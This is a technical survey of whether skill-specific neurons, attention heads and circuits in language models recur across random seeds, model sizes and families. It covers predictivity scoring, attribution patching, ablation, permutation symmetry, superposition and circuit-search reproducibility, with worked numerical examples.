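# Consistency of skill-specific units across random seeds, model sizes and model families

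## What a skill-specific unit is and when two models share one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers built from repeated parts. Some of these parts matter a great deal for arithmetic and very little for grammar. Researchers have located such skill-specific parts in many models, usually by studying one model at a time. It is less clear how consistently the same parts appear in a model trained from another random seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights), in a larger model, or in one from another family, with a different architecture and training recipe. Answering this requires first defining what counts as a part and what makes parts of two models the same.

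### Neurons, attention heads and groups

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later ones. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward layer, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

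$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one position after normalization, the $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of the vector $\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. The medium-sized GPT-2 model in that study has 98,304 neurons. Many newer models have a slightly more complicated MLP, but the definition still applies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines neurons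 as the coordinates of the vector just before the MLP's last matrix.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) note in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* that several authors also use "neuron" for a dimension of the model's representation of a token, which is a coordinate of the residual stream. An MLP neuron belongs to one layer and has its own weights, whereas every layer writes to a residual-stream dimension and no nonlinearity acts on that dimension alone. The number of "neurons" two models share in one sense is therefore little evidence of how many they share in the other.

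Attention heads are much coarser units than neurons. Li and Subramani count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in each of the five models they compare, against 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. The choice between them affects the results. When they disabled the heads and blocks that mattered most for one task, performance on unrelated tasks fell about as much as performance on the task itself. Disabling the corresponding sets of neurons reduced performance on their own task far more than on others. Many studies also look for groups. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. A "unit" can therefore be a neuron, a residual-stream dimension, a head or a group.

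### Finding units by what their activations predict

Researchers locate a skill by scoring every unit on a task and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They can score a unit by how well its activation predicts the right answer. Wang and colleagues did this in RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on seven classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

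Their method begins by placing 127 trainable vectors, called soft prompts, in front of each input. They train only these vectors and leave the model's own weights alone. For a neuron $N$ and a soft-prompt token $p$, they then compute a baseline, which is the neuron's mean activation on that token over the training set:

$$a_{\text{bsl}}(N,p) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} a(N,p,x)$$

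On held-out examples, a simple rule assigns label 1 whenever the activation exceeds the baseline and label 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Acc}(N,p)$ is the share of examples that the rule gets right. A neuron that is reliably low for favourable reviews carries as much information as one that is reliably high, so Wang and colleagues take

$$\mathrm{Pred}(N,p) = \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(N,p),\; 1-\mathrm{Acc}(N,p)\big)$$

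They keep the best value over all tokens in a prompt, repeat the whole procedure with five separately trained prompts $P_1, \dots, P_5$, and average:

$$\mathrm{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\;\max_{p \in P_i}\,\mathrm{Pred}(N,p)$$

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a neuron's activations on token $p_1$ over four training reviews are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a baseline of 0.5, and that a similar sum for token $p_2$ gives 0.3. Four held-out reviews then produce these activations:

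| Held-out review | Label | Activation on $p_1$ (baseline 0.5) | Activation on $p_2$ (baseline 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A delight" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "Warm and funny" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "A dull mess" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "I walked out" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On $p_1$ the rule misses only the second review, so accuracy and predictivity are both 0.75. On $p_2$ the rule is wrong every time, so its accuracy is 0 and its predictivity is 1. The neuron's score for this prompt is the higher predictivity, 1. If the other four prompts give 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, the neuron's overall predictivity is the average of the five scores, 0.85.

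Four reviews are far too few in practice, because the score cannot fall below 0.5 and taking the best of 127 tokens gives each neuron many chances to score well by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore used thousands of held-out examples and compared the results with those from a RoBERTa with random weights. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, the best neurons of the untrained network reached 52.8%. The best single neuron of the trained network reached 91.6%, close to the 91.8% that the whole model scored with its tuned prompt. They called the top-scoring neurons skill neurons. The term is now also used for neurons whose disruption harms one task more than others, which is a stronger property.

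### Finding units by what would change the output

A neuron can predict the answer without helping to produce it. Activation patching tests whether a unit has a causal role by running the model on one input, replacing that unit's activation with its value on a contrasting input, and measuring how the output changes. This takes a lot of compute because every unit needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units together, using two forward passes, which compute the model's outputs, and one backward pass, which computes gradients (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

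Han and colleagues explain the idea with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect and call for different answers. After "The keys on the table" the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". Let $L$ be the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". For neuron $i$, with activations $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ on the two inputs, the attribution is

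$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.4 (again invented figures). Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, which means that the plural activation adds an estimated 0.6 to the lead of "are" over "is". The score is zero if the neuron separates the two nouns sharply but has no influence on the verb, because its gradient is then zero. The score is also zero if the neuron influences the verb but has the same activation after both nouns. Han and colleagues sum these scores over all the pairs in a task.

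The gradient is a local slope, though, and replacing an activation can be a large step. If $M$ is the measured output, $a$ the activation and $\delta$ the change made to it, then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

and attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. ($H$ holds the second derivatives, the curvature.) Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of everything downstream of the unit. Over fourteen pairings of a model with a task, the average error on the five most important units ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head with a known role in working out who receives an object ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by the estimate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found a separate source of misses in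 attention itself: where a head's attention is already close to all or nothing, the slope is nearly flat and a large effect looks small.

Using more prompts does not necessarily remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates are wrong for the same components in much the same way from prompt to prompt, and that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. So a unit may appear on one model's list but not another's because the estimate failed in one of them. Lists can differ even within one model. When Li and Subramani applied two gradient-based scoring methods to the same tasks, the two sets of neurons had an average overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical.

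### Checking with ablation

Because predictivity is a correlation and attribution an approximation, careful studies also ablate the units they select, replacing the units' activations while the model performs the task to see what ability it loses. Attribution can be a poor approximation. Syed and colleagues found that in a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects of actual patching ($R^2 = 0.27$).

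The effect of ablating a unit depends on the value that replaces its activation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) lists the usual options: zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its value on some other input (resampling). An activation can be treated as a constant part plus a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that, for attention heads, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

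Zero ablation can therefore make an uninformative unit look important. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers have adjusted to that constant, so removing it breaks them even though the head carries no information about the text. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, but a unit that is usually either very high or very low may never take its mean value in normal use. Resampling inserts a value that does occur, though the result depends on which other input supplied it. Han and colleagues use the value from the other half of a minimal pair. They always test neurons on a different task from the one used to select them. For example, when the model works on the sum 86 + 15, neurons selected for verb agreement receive the activations they would have had on 86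 + 16.

Replacing a unit's outputs with zeros often gives similar results to replacing them with means. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41% with zeros and by 36% with means. Disabling five randomly chosen heads lowered it by about 6%. Experiments need a random control like this whichever replacement value they use, because disabling enough of a network will lower performance on every task.

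### What could make two units the same

If a study finds a sentiment neuron at position 512 of layer 7, there is no reason to expect the neuron at that position in a retrained copy of the model to have the same role. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the layer's output, so the position where a role ends up is an accident of the training run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about attention heads, whose numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Layer numbers are slightly more informative because layers run in a fixed order, but they are not directly comparable between models of different depths.

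Units in different models have to be matched by something other than their location in the network. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can agree. Functional universality means that the networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and algorithmic universality means that they do so by the same steps. Representational universality means that their internal vectors contain the same information, such as a token's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components, such as single neurons or heads, perform the same specialized computation in different models. All four are usually matters of degree.

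Two models can behave alike but use different algorithms or components. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 small transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and check the result, while others look for duplicates by counting. All are at least 96% accurate, so their outputs are hard to tell apart. The same thing seems to happen in real language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", both GPT-2 and the Pythia models can supply "Mary", but earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on found one circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) in the GPT-2 models and another in Pythia. Sun and Toneva's own measure of shared method, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.13 between the two families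 and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The presence of the same skill in two model families is therefore weak evidence that they share the units behind it.

Trott approaches the matter from the side of evidence, and lists five respects in which a component of one model might correspond to a component of another:

| Axis | What would have to match |
|---|---|
| Function | Both components meet the same definition of what they do, wherever they sit |
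| Position | Both sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | Both emerge after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | Both interact in the same way with other components |
| Configuration | Both occupy a similar region of weight-space, or have a similar geometry |

Trott's "function" describes a single component, so it is closer to Gurnee and colleagues' implementation universality than to their functional universality. His best case for correspondence is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Across models of many sizes, induction heads match on four axes: they perform this same function, appear at similar relative depths, form after similar amounts of training, and depend on a partner head that attends to the previous token. Most units will match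 less closely. In Trott's own experiment on previous-token heads, timing was more consistent across seeds than position.

Every comparison so far pairs a component in one model with a component in another. It is a different claim that two models divide their skills among units in a similar pattern. Suppose that in one model addition and multiplication share 200 of their top 1,000 neurons, while addition and verb agreement share five, and that a second model shows the same overlaps. The models then share a pattern even if no neuron in the second behaves like any neuron in the first, because each overlap is measured within a single model. Han and colleagues computed the overlap between every pair of tasks in six models from four families, without matching neurons across models. Largely the same tasks shared neurons in each model (an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be the same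 ordering throughout). Conversely, a neuron that responds to commas may have an excellent counterpart in another model, but that match doesn't show how either model separates arithmetic from grammar.

To remove a skill by disabling its units, researchers need to know which units to disable. A list made for one model helps with another only if the listed units have identifiable counterparts there. If the two models share only a pattern of specialization, researchers have reason to expect a separable set of units in the second model, but they have to search for those units from scratch.

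## Why separately trained networks might share neurons or fail to

Two models trained on similar text have to learn much the same things, which is a reason to expect them to have similar parts. Cao and Yamins argued in 2021 that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that master the same hard task should come to resemble one another. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), Yamins and Nayebi have since extended the argument to single MLP neurons. But many different weight settings can produce the same or nearly the same function. A search can still pair up neurons if two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, but there may be no pairs to find if the networks mix the same information across neurons in different ways.

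### Reordering a layer

Take a layer with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, three neurons and no biases. Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The second network below has the same three neurons in another order, and each neuron has kept its incoming and outgoing weights. For the input (3, 1), the two networks compute:

| Position | First network | Activation × output weight | Second network | Activation × output weight |
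|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU($x_1$) | 3 × 2 = 6 | ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 2 | ReLU($x_2$) | 1 × (−1) = −1 | ReLU($x_1$) | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 3 | ReLU($x_1 - x_2$) | 2 × 3 = 6 | ReLU($x_2$) | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Output | | 11 | | 11 |

The outputs agree for every other input too. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders the neurons, then

$$\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\,\sigma(P\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + P\mathbf{b}_{\text{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}})$$

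because $\sigma$ treats each coordinate separately, so that reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it, and $P^{\top}$ then restores the original order. This property is called permutation symmetry. Three neurons have six possible orders. A layer of the medium-sized GPT-2 model has 4,096 neurons, and the number of orders is astronomical.

A neuron's position in one training run is no guide to its role in another, because training does not favour any particular order of the neurons in a layer. Their initial weights all come from the same random distribution, and the usual optimizers (the rules that adjust weights during training) update a reordered network in the correspondingly reordered way. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that this is true even of Adam, long the usual optimizer for language models, which scales each weight's update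 separately.

### Why individual neurons are special directions

Without a nonlinear function, a layer would have far more freedom than this. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of a network that only multiplies by two matrices, $f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}$. For any rotation $O$,

$$\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}_2O^{-1})(O\mathbf{W}_1)\mathbf{x}$$

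so the hidden layer can rotate freely while the next layer compensates. Each coordinate of the rotated layer is a blend of all the old ones. Two such networks could agree perfectly in their outputs without a single pair of matching neurons.

Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron removes this freedom. Suppose that two neurons receive 1 and −1 before ReLU, which turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the rotation has changed the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term privileged basis for a set of coordinates that the architecture makes special in this way. It also cautions that a layer with a privileged basis has an incentive to line its features up with its neurons, but often doesn't.

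Brown and colleagues tested how much the neuron directions matter. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the inputs to its first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when they gave those layers random weights and never trained them.

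Separately trained networks may not arrive at the same neurons. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points, finding the reordering of neurons that best aligned each pair, and measuring how strongly the matched neurons varied together. In theory, infinitely wide networks would match perfectly, because the randomness of the starting weights averages out. But the match hardly improved with width in the networks they could train, which were up to 32 times as wide as a standard small network. Two trained networks also matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were very narrow.

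Earlier work found that researchers can often average the weights of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy, once they reorder one network's neurons to fit the other's. This seemed to support convergence, but it is poor evidence that the neurons correspond, because wide networks tolerate noise. Brown and colleagues found that averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at greater widths.

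Their results come from image classifiers and are averaged over all neurons in all layers, which could hide a small minority of neurons that match very well. They also copied the first two blocks of one network into a second, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from a new random start. The neurons in those layers then matched much better. Part of the divergence between runs apparently begins near the input and affects what the later layers learn. By the same reasoning, two fine-tuned versions of one base model should be easier to match than two models trained from scratch.

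### The weaker case for the residual stream

The dimensions of the residual stream are not protected from rotation in this way, because layers read from the stream and write to it only through matrices. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) observe in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to compensate would produce a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. By this argument, a residual-stream dimension has no more meaning than any other direction in the stream.

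In real transformers, some residual-stream dimensions stand out from the rest. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream dimensions, and found extreme values in 20 to 60 dimensions of a typical layer. In randomly chosen coordinates, those values would have been spread thinly over all the dimensions. They ruled out normalization and numerical rounding as causes. Transformers trained just as well when forced to use a randomly rotated stream, so the model does not need special coordinates. The researchers therefore mainly suspected the optimizer, Adam.

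Adam divides the step for each weight by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Ordinary gradient descent would step along (3, 4), but Adam's first step is equally long in both coordinates. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam steps straight along it. Adam's training path therefore depends on the coordinates, even when changing them leaves the function the same. Singh demonstrates this inside attention heads, using pairs of transformers that start as the same function and differ only by a rotation within each head. The pairs stay equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separate at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend are 56% apart.

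Two further experiments support the suspicion about the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model with 12 million parameters and found that its special coordinates disappeared when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant of Adam that keeps its gradient statistics in rotated coordinates, which effectively eliminated the extreme values. The same dimensions stood out whatever the input, so they may be by-products of the optimizer, unrelated to any skill.

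A residual-stream dimension can carry some information of its own, though. De Varda and colleagues matched each dimension of one model with its most correlated dimension in another, across 12 language models from six families. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did slightly better than the random ones in every comparison, but a rotation chosen to maximize the match did far better than either. In models that differed only in random seed, the advantage of the original coordinates was close to zero before training and grew as training went on. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a dimension may inherit its behaviour from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. If so, residual-stream dimensions match across models only because those neurons do, and studies that look for skills in these dimensions should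 find weaker matches than studies of MLP neurons.

### Superposition

MLP neurons may also lack counterparts, because a model seems to need more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being French or the current word being a surname. Because few features are active at once, a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons by giving each one its own combination of neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition does not determine which features share a neuron, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) treats different mixtures as inevitable when networks start from different random weights. Two models can therefore represent the same features without having matching neurons.

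*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) analyzes how superposition affects neuron-by-neuron comparisons. If one model combines features 1 and 2 in one neuron and features 3 and 4 in the next, while another model combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best-matched neurons share only one of their two features and have a correlation of only 0.5. Every neuron has a perfect match only if both models mix the same features in the same proportions, though the neurons' order and sign may differ.

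Longon and colleagues then tested whether training produces such differences. They generated data from 64 artificial features and trained pairs of tiny networks, identical except for the random seed, to compress the data into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and reconstruct it. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features. Yet when they compared how the neurons combined the shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each network, which rewrites the network's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger learned dictionary. The dictionaries matched much better than the neurons had, except in the 8-neuron pair, which had fewer features in common. So a failed search for matching neurons does not show that the second model lacks the feature.

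### How mixing lowers a correlation

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, express the effect as a ratio of signal to interference. Let $z$ be the strength of a feature that two models share, scaled to have variance 1. The neuron that carries it most cleanly in each model also responds to other things. After rescaling, which does not affect a correlation, the two activations are

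$$a = z + \varepsilon_A, \qquad b = z + \varepsilon_B$$

If the feature contributes $s$ times as much variance to each neuron as everything else together, then $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ each have variance $1/s$. Assume also that the interference in one model is unrelated to the interference in the other and to $z$. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is then just the variance of $z$, which is 1, and each neuron has a total variance of $1 + 1/s$. Their correlation is

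$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/s} = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

This is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the feature. A neuron with four times as much interference as signal ($s = 0.25$) correlates with its counterpart at 0.2. The correlation is 0.5 when signal and interference are equal ($s = 1$) and 0.9 when there is nine times as much signal as interference ($s = 9$). If the two models isolate the feature to different degrees, the correlation is the geometric mean of the two shares. For example, a neuron with a share of 0.9 and a counterpart with a share of 0.2 correlate at only about 0.42. A neuron that mainly represents one skill can therefore appear to have no counterpart if the other model's version has much more interference.

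The independence assumption is plausible if the interference in each model is a random mixture from a very large pool of minor features, since two such mixtures will rarely overlap. It would fail if training tended to put the same unrelated features in one neuron, perhaps because they never occur in the same text. Correlations would then be higher than the formula gives, and some polysemantic neurons would have close counterparts in other models. Still, the neurons that recur should mostly be those that respond to a single feature. In GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with close counterparts across seeds were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of single-feature neurons.

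### Which features get a clean neuron

Dravid and colleagues go on to ask which features a network should isolate when it cannot isolate them all. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much a clean representation of each would improve the network's predictions, and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ falls as

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Let $s_r$ be the signal-to-interference ratio of the neuron that carries feature $r$ most cleanly. They take the value of this neuron to be $w_r\log(1+s_r)$, which follows from treating it as a noisy reading of the feature. The logarithm gives diminishing returns: raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 9 to 19. A layer's total variance grows in proportion to its number of neurons $N$, and every neuron has some minimum of noise, so the ratios can add up to no more than a fixed multiple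 of $N$. The network's problem is then

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

At the best allocation, a little more of the budget must be worth the same wherever the network spends it. This means that $w_r/(1+s_r)$ takes the same value for every feature that gets a share. Solving for $s_r$ gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r \ge r_0$$

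The cutoff rank $r_0$ separates features that are at least partly isolated from those that stay entirely in superposition. Adding up the $s_r$ shows that the budget $\kappa N$ grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff itself grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Dravid and colleagues count a feature as shareable if $s_r$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$ greater than 1. Each such feature must have a neuron to itself, because two features cannot both supply more than half the variance of one neuron. The number of shareable features is

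$$r_0\,(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta} \;\propto\; N^{1/\beta}$$

Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, larger models have more shareable neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total.

Invented values make the effect easier to see. With $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the cutoff is $1 + \sqrt{N}$, or 101 for a model with 10,000 neurons and 1,001 for one with a million. The correlation between counterparts in two models of the same size is then $1 - (r/r_0)^2$:

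| Rank of the feature | Correlation, 10,000 neurons | Correlation, 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.65 | above 0.99 |
| 200 | no isolated neuron | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | no isolated neuron | no isolated neuron |

With a threshold of $\tau = 3$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, the smaller models share about 50 neurons and the larger ones about 500. The larger models have a hundred times as many neurons but only ten times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

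Rarer skills should therefore gain clean, shareable neurons only in larger models. Features that help with nearly every sentence rank high enough to get a neuron even in a small model, while a feature that helps with only one programming language gets one only when the model is large enough for the cutoff to include it. However, an uncommon feature may still rank high if it greatly improves predictions whenever it occurs.

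The derivation assumes that the models rank features in the same order, which is reasonable for models trained on similar data. If one developer trains on much more code than another, a feature could be above the cutoff in one model and below it in the other. The derivation also assumes that superposition persists, with the number of features growing at least as fast as the number of neurons. If useful features ran out, a large enough model could give each one its own neuron, and the shared count would level off. The result also depends on $\beta$. If importance fell more slowly, with $\beta$ below 1, the shared count could grow in proportion to $N$. The exponents that Dravid and colleagues measured in language models, about 0.5 to 0.7, would put $\beta$ between roughly 1.4 and 2, but testing the theory would require measuring $\beta$ separately.

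A more basic doubt is whether single neurons matter as much as the formula assumes. The formula scores each feature only by its cleanest neuron, but later layers can combine many neurons and may recover a widely spread feature perfectly well, which would leave less reason to isolate it. De Varda and colleagues argue that concentrating information in a few units could reduce interference between features, though they did not test this directly. Dravid and colleagues simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted growth with their matching procedure. But they built the optimal allocation into the simulated neurons, so the simulation tests the matching procedure and not whether training produces such an allocation. They leave a derivation from training dynamics to future work.

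The theory also concerns single features, but a skill usually depends on many. Arithmetic needs features for digits, which occur in all kinds of text, and perhaps features for carrying from one column to the next, which matter much less often. A smaller model might then have counterparts to a large model's digit neurons but not to its carrying neurons, so only part of a list of arithmetic neurons would transfer.

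## How reproducible the search is within one trained model

Suppose researchers look for arithmetic neurons in two models, match up the models' neurons, and find that the two lists barely overlap. The models may use different neurons, or the search might have returned a different list even if rerun on the first model with new prompts. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to repeat the search in a single trained model. Its weights stay the same, so any disagreement comes from the search. Li and Subramani's two scoring methods chose largely different neurons for the same tasks, which suggests that this disagreement can be large.

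### Five trials in one RoBERTa model

Wang and colleagues report that skill neurons "generally and stably emerge". They used five trials for each predictivity score, which differed only in the initial values of the soft prompts and the order of the training data. All five used the same RoBERTa-base, so they cannot show whether a RoBERTa retrained from another seed would have the same skill neurons.

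The trials do show that, on most tasks, one or two neurons in this model predict the answer about as well as the whole model does with a tuned prompt:

| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best skill neurons | Best neurons of an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 52.8% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| TweetEval (positive, negative or neutral tweets) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
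| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 32.2% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% |
| AG News (business or sport) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| DBpedia (company or athlete) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 60.9% |

TweetEval is the exception. Its best neurons fall 14 points short of the whole model and beat those of an untrained network by less than 8. They also vary most between trials, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. TweetEval has three possible answers, but so does MNLI, where the neurons do nearly as well as the model, so the number of answers cannot be the whole explanation. (For both tasks, the neuron figure comes from a small classifier that reads one top neuron for each of two yes-or-no subtasks.)

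Wang and colleagues use "stability" to mean that about as many neurons reach each level of predictivity in every trial, but these may not be the same neurons. For example, two trials could each produce 50 neurons that score above 85% and have none in common. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the top neurons overlap between trials.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repeated searches find the same neurons. Because predictivity is averaged over the trials, a neuron near the top must have predicted well in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues also replaced the words that the model fills in as its answer, such as "Positive", with random words. Across five such choices, the neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. That figure covers every neuron, though, and the top hundred could change considerably without lowering it much. They also adapted the same RoBERTa in two other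 ways, by training small inserted layers or only the bias terms. Disrupting the skill neurons still harmed these versions' performance, which suggests that the neurons acquired their role during the original training.

### Rerunning a circuit search on resampled prompts

Circuit searches usually score the connections between heads and MLP blocks, called edges, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: working out who receives an object, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a span of years with a later year. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by bootstrapping (sampling with replacement), so every new dataset repeats some prompts and omits others. They then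 ran the whole search on each new dataset.

To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Circuits found from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.56 across all models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The circuits also reproduced the models' behavior rather poorly, giving a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Overlap rose to about 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues drew new prompts from the same generator, and to 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, though the paraphrasing figure excludes the verb agreement task. They take this to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording. It is surprising that new prompts gave higher overlap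 than resampled ones, because new samples should vary about as much as resamples of an old one if they are equally large.

Much of the variation in edge scores remains even when effects are measured exactly. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the variation often exceeded the average. If a search averages such scores and then applies a cutoff, edges near the cutoff will move in and out of the circuit as the prompts change.

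The search settings also matter. In the instruction-tuned Llama, seven reasonable configurations produced quite different circuits for the task with years. One circuit had 10 edges and another had 28, and they shared only 3, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since a circuit of 10 edges cannot score above 0.36 against one of 28. On verb agreement, the configurations matched the most typical circuit much better, with indices from 0.53 to 1. But these circuits gave the full model's answer on only about a quarter of inputs, so a search can be fairly consistent without finding a circuit that explains the behaviour.

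Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where no amount of data could single out one correct circuit. One would expect non-identifiability to cause instability, but small samples or crude estimates can also cause it, and better methods could fix those.

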